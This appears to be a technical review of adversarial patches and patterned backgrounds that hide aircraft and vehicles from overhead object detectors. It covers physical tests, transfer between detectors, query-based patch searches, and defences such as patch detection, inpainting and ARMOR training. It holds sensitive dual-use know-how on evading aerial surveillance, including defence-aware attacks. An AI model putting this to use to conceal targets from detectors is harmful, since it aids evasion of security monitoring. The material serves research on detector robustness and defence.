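Tests of printed patches for hiding aircraft also used model aircraft. Lian and colleagues tested AP-PA, their method for patches that lie on or beside an aircraft, in two ways. In the first, they photographed printed patches and inserted the photographs into an aerial image from a public dataset. This test included the camera's effect on the patches' colours, but the aircraft, ground and lighting came from the existing image. The detector no longer detected some of the aircraft.

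They then photographed model aircraft with printed patches from several angles and distances. They report that the patches worked on most of the models, and give example pictures and scores. They give no success rate, so the test shows that a printed patch can work on a model, but not how often it does.

The physical test of CBA, in which the aircraft stands on a patterned background, is much more detailed. Lian and colleagues describe it as proportionally scaled and list scores for 18 separate aircraft. The table below gives the average score for a selection of the detectors, each tested with a patch computed against it. A score of 0 means the detector did not report the aircraft. No scores fall between 0 and 0.2, so they probably recorded anything below about 0.2 as zero.

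| Detector | AP-PA patch on the aircraft | AP-PA patch beside the aircraft | CBA pattern around the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.038 | 0.771 | 0.000 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.851 | 0.774 | 0.014 |
| YOLOv5n | 0.704 | 0.764 | 0.000 |
| SSD | 0.246 | 0.929 | 0.000 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.503 | 0.968 | 0.264 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.867 | 0.889 | 0.022 |
| VarifocalNet | 0.701 | 0.847 | 0.438 |

In the full results, the surrounding pattern gave the lowest average against each of the 16 detectors, and ten of them missed all 18 aircraft. These are by far the strongest results for any printed patch seen from above.

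Faster R-CNN's average of 0.264 combines very different results for individual aircraft. The detector missed eleven, scored three at about 0.3, and still found four with scores above 0.9, so an attacker trying to hide a row of aircraft from it would have left some detectable.

When printed, small patches beside the aircraft were weaker than patches on the aircraft against 14 of the 16 detectors, whereas in the digital test of AP-PA they were stronger against seven of ten. The order reversed for Faster R-CNN, Swin Transformer and YOLOv5n. Ground strips around cars also lost their digital advantage in print, so two separate sets of measurements suggest that digital tests overestimate the effectiveness of patches next to the target.

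The surrounding pattern worked better than a patch on the aircraft, even though it lies entirely on the ground. Woo and Lee's argument about placement may explain the difference, because a pattern that touches the aircraft on all sides leaves less room for error than a strip or square some distance away. The pattern is also much larger than the AP-PA patches, so its area may matter as much as its position.

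The tables include no scores for bare aircraft or for a random background of the same size. The high scores with weak patches suggest that the detectors usually detected the model aircraft easily. One of the 18 may be an exception, because several detectors missed it even with patches that left nearly all the others with scores above 0.8. They might have missed it without any patch.

The lack of a control with a random background is a more serious gap. Any garish floor under a model aircraft looks unlike the aprons in the detectors' training images, and random strips around cars had a clear effect in digital tests. Without this control, it is unclear how much of the result comes from the computed pattern.

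### Striped trucks

Striped Russian trucks were reported in 2026, but it is unclear whether the stripes are similar to printed adversarial patches. They count as adversarial patches only if someone computed them against a detector, which cannot be determined from a photograph. Measuring their effect would require running the same detector on striped and plain trucks filmed from the same height and in the same light. A striped truck surviving a journey would not show that the stripes fooled a detector, because a human pilot may have been looking for the truck, or no one may have been looking for it.

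## Transfer to other detectors

Attackers seldom know which detector an operator uses, yet most of the strong results so far come from testing a patch on the detector used to create it. If the patch works on no other model, an operator can defeat it by switching detectors. Some patches transfer in overhead images, but how well they transfer varies greatly between pairs of detectors. Part of the apparent transfer is just the effect of covering the target.

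### Why a patch may or may not transfer

Developers often train detectors on the same few datasets, and many detectors start from the same backbone, the part of the network that extracts visual features. Two such detectors may respond to similar edges, colours and textures, so a pattern that disrupts one can also disrupt the other.

A single optimisation step shows what this depends on. Suppose the attacker changes the patch by a small step of size η that lowers the loss L₁ of one model. The loss L₂ of a second model then changes by about

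change in L₂ ≈ −η · |∇L₁| · |∇L₂| · cos θ

where ∇L₁ and ∇L₂ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the patch's colours, and θ is the angle between them. If the same colour changes lower both losses, θ is small and the step works on both models. At 90 degrees the step does nothing to the second model, and beyond 90 degrees it makes the vehicle easier to detect.

Detectors can differ in their grids, receptive fields, training images and scoring, and any of these differences can make a patch transfer less well. In the AP-PA benchmark of aircraft patches, Lian and colleagues noticed that patches made for similar detectors looked similar. The patches for four sizes of YOLOv5 shared a style, while those for Faster R-CNN and Swin Transformer looked quite different.

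### Attacking several models, or querying one

An attacker can try to improve transfer by computing the patch against several models at once, known as an ensemble:

L(P) = w₁L₁(P) + w₂L₂(P) + … + wₙLₙ(P)

The weights w set how much each model counts. Each step follows the combined gradient, so colour changes that help against only one model have less influence. The computation grows with the number of models, and the patch may be weaker against each model than a patch optimised for that model alone.

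In their simulated city, Shrestha and colleagues added the losses of a segmentation model and a detector, dividing both by the vehicle's area so that neither loss would dominate. They also describe a method by Huang and colleagues that uses altered copies of a single model as an ensemble.

An attacker who can submit images to the target model can search for a patch without gradients. Tang and colleagues did this for aerial detectors with differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate patches. In its basic form, the algorithm picks three of them, a, b and c, and builds a new one:

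v = a + F · (b − c)

F sets the size of the change. The algorithm mixes some values of v into an existing candidate, submits the result to the detector and keeps whichever version gives the lower score. Over many rounds, the population moves towards patterns that hide the target.

Searching for a patch by querying the detector takes many queries. Du and colleagues' car patch has 96,000 adjustable numbers, so estimating the gradient by changing one number at a time would take about 96,000 queries per step. Differential evolution avoids that calculation, but each query shows only whether one candidate is better than another. The attacker also needs access to the detector's output, which a military operator is unlikely to provide. A patch found this way is fitted to the queried model and may not transfer to others.

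### Ten detectors tested against one another

In the AP-PA benchmark, Lian and colleagues computed a patch against each of ten detectors and tested every patch digitally on all ten. The first table gives average precision (AP) with the patch on the aircraft. AP without a patch is 100%, so a lower figure means a stronger patch. Each row is a patch, and each column is the detector it was tested on. Bold figures are for patches tested on the detector they were computed against, and 5n to 5x are the five sizes of YOLOv5.

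| Patch computed against | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | 5n | 5s | 5m | 5l | 5x | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | **6** | 66 | 80 | 73 | 81 | 79 | 78 | 69 | 48 | 86 |
| YOLOv3 | 19 | **59** | 75 | 66 | 74 | 73 | 75 | 35 | 29 | 83 |
| YOLOv5n | 64 | 89 | **84** | 85 | 92 | 89 | 92 | 37 | 40 | 81 |
| YOLOv5s | 9 | 65 | 78 | **64** | 75 | 74 | 76 | 54 | 38 | 84 |
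| YOLOv5m | 13 | 67 | 78 | 67 | **74** | 75 | 78 | 54 | 42 | 84 |
| YOLOv5l | 12 | 66 | 78 | 67 | 74 | **72** | 75 | 56 | 41 | 84 |
| YOLOv5x | 9 | 66 | 78 | 66 | 75 | 75 | **74** | 55 | 40 | 84 |
| Faster R-CNN | 14 | 77 | 85 | 81 | 85 | 84 | 85 | **33** | 34 | 80 |
| SSD | 28 | 73 | 82 | 78 | 80 | 81 | 82 | 31 | **25** | 79 |
| Swin Transformer | 66 | 81 | 85 | 84 | 86 | 86 | 86 | 30 | 34 | **74** |
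| Random pattern | 94 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 96 | 97 | 97 | 81 | 76 | 89 |

With the patches applied, average AP was 56% on the detectors they were trained against and 66% on the others. Transfer was strongest from YOLOv5x to YOLOv2, where AP fell to 8.7%. The paper's headline black-box drop of 85 points comes from this pair and is measured from the random pattern.

AP depended more on the detector under test than on the model used to compute the patch. Averaged over the nine patches computed against other models, AP was 26% on YOLOv2 and 83% on Swin Transformer. Averaged by source model, AP ranged only from 59% to 74%. On Swin Transformer, patches computed against other models lowered AP by only 6 points more than the random pattern did.

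How well a patch transfers depends partly on whether the two detectors belong to the same family. On the four larger versions of YOLOv5, average AP was 71% with the detectors' own patches, 73% with patches computed against one of the other three, and 72% with the YOLOv3 patch. It was 83% with patches computed against SSD, Faster R-CNN or Swin Transformer.

Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, was more vulnerable to patches made using Swin Transformer and the one-stage detector SSD than to patches made using Faster R-CNN itself. Transfer therefore doesn't follow the division into one-stage, two-stage and transformer detectors. All three detectors apparently came from the same software library, so similar image processing or training settings may have helped the patches transfer.

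The highest AP for any transferred patch was 92%, when the patch optimised on YOLOv5n was tested on YOLOv5x, a detector from the same family. The optimisation of this patch probably went wrong. When Lian and colleagues recomputed it at 150 by 150 pixels instead of 50 by 50, it reduced AP to 83% on YOLOv5x and 21% on YOLOv2.

Other pairs changed even more with resolution. The YOLOv2 patch reduced Faster R-CNN's AP to 69% at the lower resolution and to 15% at 150 by 150 pixels. With the Swin Transformer patch, the same detector's AP instead rose from 30% to 75% at the higher resolution. The choice of loss also mattered. With Thys and colleagues' method, a YOLOv3 patch reduced YOLOv2's AP to 6.9%, which is lower than the headline result. A single figure in the table is therefore weak evidence of how well patches transfer between two designs.

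The second table gives the results with the patch beside the aircraft.

| Patch computed against | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | 5n | 5s | 5m | 5l | 5x | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | **21** | 72 | 51 | 65 | 65 | 66 | 67 | 42 | 48 | 69 |
| YOLOv3 | 55 | **65** | 57 | 67 | 67 | 73 | 68 | 46 | 49 | 58 |
| YOLOv5n | 58 | 64 | **39** | 66 | 67 | 70 | 68 | 41 | 47 | 67 |
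| YOLOv5s | 56 | 69 | 58 | **61** | 70 | 74 | 71 | 35 | 48 | 59 |
| YOLOv5m | 55 | 64 | 52 | 54 | **55** | 63 | 62 | 41 | 41 | 64 |
| YOLOv5l | 57 | 67 | 58 | 57 | 64 | **54** | 64 | 34 | 43 | 63 |
| YOLOv5x | 53 | 66 | 58 | 61 | 64 | 69 | **63** | 40 | 49 | 65 |
| Faster R-CNN | 53 | 72 | 57 | 70 | 72 | 75 | 74 | **30** | 49 | 58 |
| SSD | 45 | 69 | 54 | 66 | 63 | 71 | 67 | 43 | **45** | 63 |
| Swin Transformer | 47 | 72 | 62 | 71 | 70 | 73 | 70 | 47 | 52 | **58** |

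Transfer was more even here, ranging from 34% (YOLOv5l to Faster R-CNN) to 75% (Faster R-CNN to YOLOv5l). A detector's own patch was the strongest in only five of the ten columns. The test did not include a random patch as a control, so any bright square could produce some of this similar effect across detectors.

Both tables probably overstate how well patches transfer, because Lian and colleagues trained all ten detectors on DOTA, while an operator may train on private images that the attacker has never seen. The desert trial used four versions of Faster R-CNN with different training, but its printed patches failed even on the detectors they were designed to fool, so the trial provides no evidence about transfer.

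### One printed background, sixteen other detectors

CBA is Lian and colleagues' attack with a patterned background. They printed the pattern computed against YOLOv5n and tested it on 16 other detectors, using 18 model aircraft. Seven of the detectors missed every aircraft. The table compares the average confidence scores for this pattern with those for the patterns computed against each detector. A score of 0 means the detector found no aircraft.

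| Detector tested | Score with its own pattern | Score with the YOLOv5n pattern | Aircraft found with the YOLOv5n pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 0.126 | 0.208 | 6 of 18 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.014 | 0.202 | 5 of 18 |
| ATSS | 0.074 | 0.147 | 7 of 18 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.264 | 0.128 | 5 of 18 |
| SSD | 0.000 | 0.082 | 3 of 18 |
| TOOD | 0.000 | 0.082 | 5 of 18 |
| FreeAnchor | 0.000 | 0.034 | 2 of 18 |
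| Swin Transformer | 0.022 | 0.029 | 2 of 18 |
| VarifocalNet | 0.438 | 0.000 | 0 of 18 |

YOLOv2, Cascade R-CNN, RetinaNet, FSAF, RepPoints and FoveaBox found no aircraft with either pattern. YOLOv5l, a larger version of the attacked detector, still found five, three of them with scores above 0.8. Its average of 0.198 was far higher than Swin Transformer's, so belonging to the same model family as the attacked detector does not explain these results.

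The detectors found some aircraft more often than others. Of the nine detectors that found at least one, seven found aircraft number 4 and seven found number 14. The shapes of these two models, or their positions on the pattern, may have left them less protected.

This is the strongest transfer reported for a printed pattern seen from above. But there was no random background as a control, so any garish floor might have had the same effect.

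The pattern computed against YOLOv2 transferred poorly to other detectors. Lian and colleagues suggest that a weak detector gives the optimisation too little information to fool a stronger one. The AP-PA results only partly support this, since the larger YOLOv2 patch worked better on Faster R-CNN and SSD than the patches computed against those detectors.

### Older patches on newer versions of YOLO

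In a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection*, Quaranta (2025) tested ten published patches on YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLOv10. Five came from Adhikari and colleagues' aircraft study, four from Thys and colleagues and one from Brown and colleagues. The targets were drones in flight, so the results are indirect evidence about vehicles seen from above.

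Quaranta trained each detector once on real images and once on real and synthetic images, then pasted the patches onto drones in 100 test photographs. The strongest patch, one of the aircraft patches, lowered mean average precision by 2 to 10 points on five of the six models. On the sixth, a YOLOv5 trained with synthetic images, the drop was 23 points, compared with 7 on the YOLOv5 trained without them. Training data can therefore greatly change a patch's effect on detectors of the same design.

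Quaranta took the old patches, which were designed for other objects, from published papers and enlarged them. These results therefore don't show that newer detectors resist patches in general. New patches computed for drones worked well on the detectors they were designed against, as the table shows for the versions trained on real images. The figures are changes in mean average precision, in percentage points, at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

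| Pattern | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest published patch | −7.5 | −9.5 | −2.8 |
| Single patch for YOLOv5 | −62.6 | −0.5 | −7.2 |
| Single patch for YOLOv8 | −6.0 | −61.6 | −1.6 |
| Single patch for YOLOv10 | −5.2 | −4.8 | −27.0 |
| Single white square | −10.3 | −7.1 | −2.7 |
| Whole surface, for YOLOv5 | −63.0 | −39.7 | −30.0 |
| Whole surface, for YOLOv8 | −49.3 | −53.7 | −28.9 |
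| Whole surface, for YOLOv10 | −47.1 | −35.7 | −40.7 |
| Whole surface, random static | −34.3 | −22.7 | −17.1 |

The single patches hardly transferred to other detectors, where they worked about as well as a white square. The strongest published patch did about the same, although its size may have differed slightly.

The whole-surface patterns repeat one small tile across the drone. Quaranta first optimised a single patch and then tiled it, but the tiled YOLOv5 patch did worse on YOLOv5 than tiled random static. The patterns in the table did better because the software tiled them during optimisation. They beat static by 24 to 31 points on the detectors they were optimised against and by 12 to 17 on the others. The patterns did transfer, but they had to cover the whole drone, and static alone accounted for more than half of their effect on the other detectors.

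Quaranta also combined the three single patches into a mosaic, a simple ensemble. The mosaic lowered precision by 43, 35 and 34 points on YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLOv10. The best of the three patches, tiled on its own, lowered precision by 39, 31 and 34 points, so combining them added little.

### The September 2026 models and the Swin attack

Shrestha and colleagues tested 11 models. They gave the attacker full access to two, the segmentation model SegFormer-B0 and the detector RetinaNet, and used the other nine to measure transfer. The patch in the printer's colours, computed against SegFormer-B0, had a net attack success of 0.127 on that model and 0.181 on FCN-R50, a model it had not been computed against. On SegFormer-B2, a larger version of SegFormer-B0, its success was only 0.017, so belonging to the same family did not help.

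The detector results provide very little evidence about transfer. The patch had almost no effect to transfer, since its net success was only about 0.02 even on RetinaNet, the detector it was made for. The similarly small figures for the other three detectors may reflect the patch's weakness more than differences between detectors.

The team also attacked two segmentation models that share a decoder, the part that turns features into a map of classes. One extracts features with ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, and the other with Swin-T, a transformer that applies attention within small windows. The first attack on the Swin-T model had a net success of only 0.002 because the optimisation failed, rather than because the model was immune.

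The transfer result was a sign of the failure. A patch computed against other models had already reached 0.036 on the same Swin-T model, and an attacker with full access should do at least as well. After the team's repairs, net success rose to 0.056.

The same repairs raised net success on the ConvNeXt-T model from 0.115 to 0.152, so the Swin-T model still appears harder to attack. The size of the gap is uncertain because each model had only one run. The repaired ConvNeXt-T patch reached 0.032 on the Swin-T model. The repaired Swin-T patch reached 0.060 on the ConvNeXt-T model, slightly more than on the Swin-T model itself.

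In the CBA test, a patch computed against another model worked better on VarifocalNet than a patch computed against VarifocalNet itself. The same happened with YOLOv5n and DETR in other tests. Results from these detectors' own patches therefore underestimate how vulnerable they are.

### Detector types missing from these tests

AP-PA, CBA, the Turin thesis and the September 2026 study did not attack any detector that draws rotated boxes, although these suit overhead images well. They also did not attack DETR or other detection transformers, or open-vocabulary detectors, which find whatever a text prompt describes. Swin Transformer uses attention to extract features, but developers usually combine it with a conventional detection stage. The newest YOLO version in any of the four is YOLOv10, so they do not cover YOLO26 or YOLO27.

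Sun and colleagues attacked DETR in drone images, and Chen and colleagues attacked four rotated-box detectors in rendered scenes. Liang and colleagues tested an open-vocabulary detector, but on people in street photographs.

The closest overhead test of an open-vocabulary model used CLIPSeg, a segmentation model. An ordinary cargo marking made it miss 33% of the vehicles it had previously found with the prompt "a car", and 37% with "a parked car". The patch in the printer's colours added only 11 percentage points to the first figure and 5 to the second, so a test of open-vocabulary detectors without such a control could greatly overstate transfer.

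## Detecting patches and hardening detectors

A garish adversarial patch on a car roof is easy to see, so an operator could run a second detector that looks for patches instead of vehicles. Every patch it found would mark a place where somebody wanted to hide something. Researchers have also tried removing patches from the image before detection, and training vehicle detectors to work despite them. A useful defence must not reduce accuracy much on ordinary images, since most vehicles carry no patch. It must also work on printed patches and against attackers who know about it. Few published tests cover all three requirements.

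### Looking for the patch

In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten took ten published patches from Thys and colleagues' work on people and Adhikari and colleagues' work on aircraft. He pasted them at random sizes and positions onto 1,667 satellite image tiles. A detector trained on these tiles found the same ten patches in 1,029 test images with an F1 score of 0.999.

That detector only had to recognise patterns from its training data. An attacker can always compute a new pattern, so a useful patch detector has to recognise patches in general. Van Etten trained a new patch detector on ten of the 24 patches computed against a vehicle detector on VisDrone, then tested it on all 24. The table gives the average result and six examples.

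| Patch | Share of vehicle's area | Opacity | In training set | F1 for vehicles | F1 for patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | – | – | – | 0.55 | – |
| Colour | 12% | 50% | yes | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Colour | 20% | 40% | yes | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Colour | 25% | 80% | no | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Colour | 25% | 100% | no | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Black and white | 25% | 100% | no | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Black and white | 20% | 75% | no | 0.38 | 0.12 |
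| Average of all 24 | | | | 0.38 | 0.68 |

Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better, but most were also easier to find. For 19 of the 24 patches, the patch detector scored higher than the vehicle detector did on vehicles without patches. Most of these patches would therefore do little to hide vehicles from an operator running both detectors.

However, this comparison favours the patch detector because it had only one class to recognise, while the vehicle detector also had to tell cars, vans, trucks and buses apart. Van Etten also does not report a false alarm rate for images without patches, where the detector might mistake awnings or shipping containers for patches. Real patches are rare, so even a low false alarm rate could make most alarms false.

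The partly transparent patches are also hard to make. Software can blend a patch with the car underneath, but an attacker would have to imitate this in print by mixing each car's colour into its patch.

The two black-and-white patches in the table almost escaped the patch detector, and one of them hid vehicles better than any other patch in the set. Van Etten suspects that their lack of colour made them look too different from the ten training patches. But two of the training patches were also grey, and the detector found four other grey patches outside the training set with scores of 0.61 to 0.89, so something else about the pattern must have mattered too.

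Most of the unseen patches that the patch detector found were closely related to those in the training set, because the same software had computed them against the same vehicle detector. The two exceptions may better indicate how well the patch detector would handle an unfamiliar attacker's patch.

Defences that rely on recognising patches work better when their training set is larger and more varied. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, collected 94 patches from 13 attack methods, pasted them into street-level photographs of people, and used the images to retrain three such defences. They then tested the defences on two kinds of clothing patch absent from the training set, and measured average precision for people after each defence had processed the image.

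| Defence | First clothing patch, before retraining | After | Second clothing patch, before retraining | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4% | 71% | 34% | 64% |
| Ad-YOLO | 18% | 22% | 8% | 38% |
| NAPGuard | 52% | 73% | 50% | 71% |

All three defences improved, but Ad-YOLO still failed on most of these images. Performance therefore depends on both the patches a defender has collected and the method trained on them.

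### Cutting out the patch and repairing the image

Software that has found a patch can also remove it. *A Cascade Defense Method for Multidomain Adversarial Attacks under Remote Sensing Detection* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes software that does this, finding patches by looking for abrupt colour changes rather than with a network trained to recognise them.

At the edge of a shadow or a grey roof, the red, green and blue values usually change by similar amounts. At the border between a red blotch and a green one, they change by very different amounts. The software therefore measures how sharply each colour channel changes at each pixel, and adds up the differences between channels:

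g = |g_R − g_G| + |g_B − g_G| + |g_B − g_R|

Here g_R, g_G and g_B are the gradients of the three channels, which measure how much each channel changes from one pixel to the next. Natural edges largely cancel out, while the borders between a patch's colours remain. The software strengthens these remaining edges, discards weak or very small areas and draws a rectangle around each area that is left. It then deletes the image inside each rectangle, and a second neural network fills the gap with plausible content based on the surroundings.

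Deleting a patch without filling in the gap made detection much worse, because the vehicle was still partly covered. Even when the gap is filled in, the result only approximates the original tank or car. The team therefore trained its detectors on vehicles with random rectangles erased, so that the detectors would rely less on any one part.

Xue and colleagues tested the method on satellite images of tanks, with patches large enough to cover the top of the vehicle. At confidence thresholds up to 0.4, YOLOv3 found 76.9% of the unpatched tanks and none of the patched ones. After the repair, it found 75.7% of the patched tanks. The corresponding figures for YOLOv4 were 98.1%, zero and 96.3%.

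These are the best recovery figures for any defence tested on overhead images, but all the patches were added to the images digitally. The team also did not design patches to evade the defence, and its tables give no score for clean images processed by the defence. Vivid paintwork or markings could trigger the same colour test, causing the defence to erase part of an ordinary vehicle.

### Can coarse patches escape?

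A patch with fewer sharp colour changes might avoid this kind of defence. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that coarse patches in printable colours may be harder to find by their gradients than the patches researchers usually test. They call this a hypothesis and did not test any defence. Their own patches lack fine detail because a camera would lose it from a height.

Some evidence suggests that smoother patches can get past defences that target sharp gradients or fine detail. Zheng and colleagues found that attackers could easily bypass a defence that smooths areas with sharp gradients if they rewarded smoothness more strongly while computing the patch. *ARMOR* reports that, in a test on overhead images of cars, JPEG compression, which removes fine detail, helped against random static but hardly at all against an optimised patch with broad blotches.

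Other results make it look less certain that patches can escape the defence. Xue and colleagues tested what appear to be blurred patches, with blur radii from 1 to 8 pixels. At low confidence thresholds, YOLOv3 found 15% to 22% of the tanks without the defence and 70% to 74% with it, so blurring weakened the attack somewhat but did not defeat the defence. However, those patches had not been optimised to have weak gradients.

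A printable patch with few colours can have sharp borders between them, and its outer edge contrasts with the vehicle. Zheng and colleagues compared ordinary patches with ones designed to resemble natural pictures, such as a dog, and found little difference in fine detail. They say the natural-looking patches are hard to detect because they bear little resemblance to the patches used to train defences. If so, a coarse patch would escape detection only if it also bore little resemblance to those training patches.

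### Restoring the vehicle under the patch

A defence can also repair the image in one step, without first marking the patch. Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024) built such a defence for drones in *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*. It sits between the camera and the detector, so an operator can add it to a detector that can't be retrained.

It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. To train it, the team took VisDrone images and pasted ordinary textures onto the vehicles, varying their size, angle and colours. The textures came from a public collection and looked somewhat like adversarial patches, but nobody had computed them against a detector. The network received the covered image and learned to output the original by minimising the squared difference between the two:

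L = Σ (x − x̂)²

Here x is the original image, x̂ is the rebuilt one, and the sum runs over all pixels. The network learns to replace a textured square on a vehicle with an estimate of the surface underneath. It has about 1.2 million parameters, which is small enough to run on a drone, and it added about 4% to the processing time per image.

The team tested it with seven detectors, including SSD, RetinaNet and two sizes of YOLOv5. For each detector, they computed a patch with full access to the model and pasted it over 20% of each vehicle's bounding box. They also tested grey squares and random patterns of the same size, controls that any test of a defence needs. The table gives the average attack success rates. The defended rates for the two controls are approximate because the team reports them as relative reductions.

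| Patch | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Grey square | 53% | 46% |
| Random pattern | 55% | 44% |
| Optimised patch | 84% | 59% |

The defence cut the optimised patch's advantage over a grey square from 31 percentage points to about 13, removing more than half of the pattern's effect. It removed only a small part of the effect of covering the vehicle. Even with the defence, an optimised patch hid more vehicles than a grey square did without it.

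These rates are averages over many confidence settings, so they can't be compared with a miss rate at one threshold. The test also left out vehicles that filled less than 0.1% of the image, or about 400 pixels at the size the detectors used. Smaller vehicles have less visible surface from which to reconstruct the rest.

Pathak and colleagues give no detection scores for clean images passed through the autoencoder. This is a serious gap, because the network rebuilds the whole image and could blur small vehicles that carry no patch. The textures always lay on vehicles during training, so the network might also replace a patterned sheet on bare ground with something like a car, though nobody has tested this.

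The team also did not test the defence against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could treat the autoencoder and the detector as a single network and optimise the patch by backpropagating the detector's scores through both. The team acknowledges that patterns unlike the training textures are likely to get past the defence, and this optimisation could search for them.

To test printed patches, the team photographed 1:50 scale toy cars from heights of 1 to 6 feet, equivalent to about 15 to 90 metres for real cars. They published one example, in which a patch hides a car from YOLOv5 and the defence makes the car detectable again. They do not report a success rate.

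### When the attacker knows the defence

Attackers can include a defence in the optimisation loop just as they include the detector. Zheng and colleagues tested this on nine defences for street-level images. Many became much weaker, including SAC, which uses a network to outline patches and then removes them.

A defence called PAD held up better. It looks for areas that differ in meaning from their surroundings and refines their outlines with a large segmentation model, which makes the process hard to optimise against. But it took about 30 seconds per image, far too slow for live drone video. In photographs of printed patches, it sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them.

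PAD's success at street level did not carry over to aerial images. *ARMOR* reports that, in tests on a street filmed from above, the detector's average confidence for cars with an optimised patch was only 0.48 with PAD, even though the attacker had not accounted for PAD. In one example, PAD found only one of two patches. The researchers suspect that the patches were too smooth to stand out and that features such as construction sites made them look more ordinary.

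Finding patches accurately is not enough to restore detection. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, NAPGuard outlined patches most accurately, but a defence called NutNet did the most to stop the attacks, even though its outlines were only average. A defence can miss part of a patch and still remove enough to break the pattern, while removing a perfectly outlined patch still leaves a hole in the image of the vehicle.

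Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee against every patch within stated limits, including patches from attackers who know the defence. ObjectSeeker, for example, masks different parts of the image in turn and runs the detector on each version, so that at least one version excludes the patch. Its guarantee holds only for patches of limited number and size, and the computation grows very quickly with the number of patches. This makes it poorly suited to overhead images, where dozens of vehicles may each carry a patch. Even with one patch per image, average precision for people was 69% with ObjectSeeker, compared with 87% for the best uncertified defences.

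### Training the detector to withstand patches

Adversarial training changes the detector itself. For each batch of images, the software first computes a patch that fools the current detector, then adjusts the detector's weights θ so that it finds the patched objects:

θ* = argmin E[max L(θ, P, x)]

Here L is the detector's error, and the maximum is over patches. Finding this maximum for every batch takes a lot of computation and data, and often makes the detector less accurate on clean images. *ARMOR* reports that an earlier adversarially trained detector lost 36% of its mean average precision on clean images. *PBCAT* (2025) extends adversarial training to a wider range of printed attacks on general detectors, and notes that there has been little research in this area.

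*ARMOR* presents a less demanding alternative for places where an operator has only a few hundred labelled images. The team used 780 training images and 63 test images of the street from Du and colleagues' study. They started from a YOLOv3 detector already trained on COWC and continued in three phases.

In the first phase, the detector trains on ordinary images of the site. In the second, software blacks out everything outside the cars' bounding boxes and places a square of random static in the middle of each car. The detector then has to learn from the cars alone, including cars with a patch on the roof. The third phase mixes these images with the originals, because a detector trained only on black backgrounds reports false objects on real ones. The finished detector works on unaltered images with no extra step.

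The next table gives the average confidence for cars in digital tests. The usual detection threshold is 0.5. The attacker computed the transferred patch against the original COWC detector, and the defence-aware patch in each row against that row's detector.

| Place | Detector | No patch | Transferred patch | Defence-aware patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | Original | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Street | Ordinary further training | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
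| Street | ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Car park | Original | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Car park | Ordinary further training | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Car park | ARMOR | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

ARMOR lowered the average on clean images by 0.04 compared with ordinary further training, a drop that would rarely cause a missed detection. With patches, it did much better than both other detectors in both places. On the street, it also beat the other defences the team tried, none of which averaged above 0.48 with the transferred patch.

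Removing the background contributed most. With the defence-aware patch on the street, random static alone raised the average from 0.14 to 0.25, and adding black backgrounds raised it to 0.59. This fits the earlier evidence that detectors depend heavily on the ground around a car. It may also explain why ARMOR kept an average of 0.78 when the attacker placed patches around the cars, although the attacker had not computed those patches against ARMOR.

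The researchers suggest a geometric explanation, in which the new detector describes cars with fewer independent features. But their estimates of that number were 1.64 with ARMOR and 1.74 without, each with a spread of more than 0.5. The comparison of training phases is stronger evidence.

The detector's confidence scores averaged 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so some cars probably scored below 0.5 and went undetected. The team does not report how many.

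The most effective of five variations on the defence-aware attack lowered the average from 0.62 to 0.48, just below the detection threshold. It started from random colours instead of the transferred patch. ARMOR still did far better than the other defences, which scored 0.14 to 0.30 on the street, but an attacker who knows about it can hide some cars and might hide more with a longer search.

The team also tried conventional adversarial training on the same small dataset, but it was unstable and gave poor results in every setting, so they left it out of the comparison. *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2025) reports better results with another hardened detector, Ad_YOLO+, which made defence-aware attacks less successful in a flight simulator.

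ARMOR has the best evidence from printed patches of any aerial defence so far. With a printed patch on a car's roof, average confidence was 0.01 for the original detector, 0.38 after ordinary further training and 0.75 with ARMOR. The street and type of patch match those in Du and colleagues' trial, so the footage may come from it. All the printed patches were transferred, so nobody has yet tested ARMOR against a printed patch computed with knowledge of it.

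The researchers also fitted printed patches to three palm-sized toy cars with pull-back motors to test the detectors under motion blur. ARMOR averaged 0.59 on the patched toys, compared with 0.23 for a detector given ordinary further training. But on the unpatched toys ARMOR averaged only 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the other detector. The researchers suspect that ARMOR relies so heavily on the appearance of the cars it trained on that blur disrupts it. Toy cars also look different from real ones, but both other detectors scored above 0.9 on the unpatched toys.
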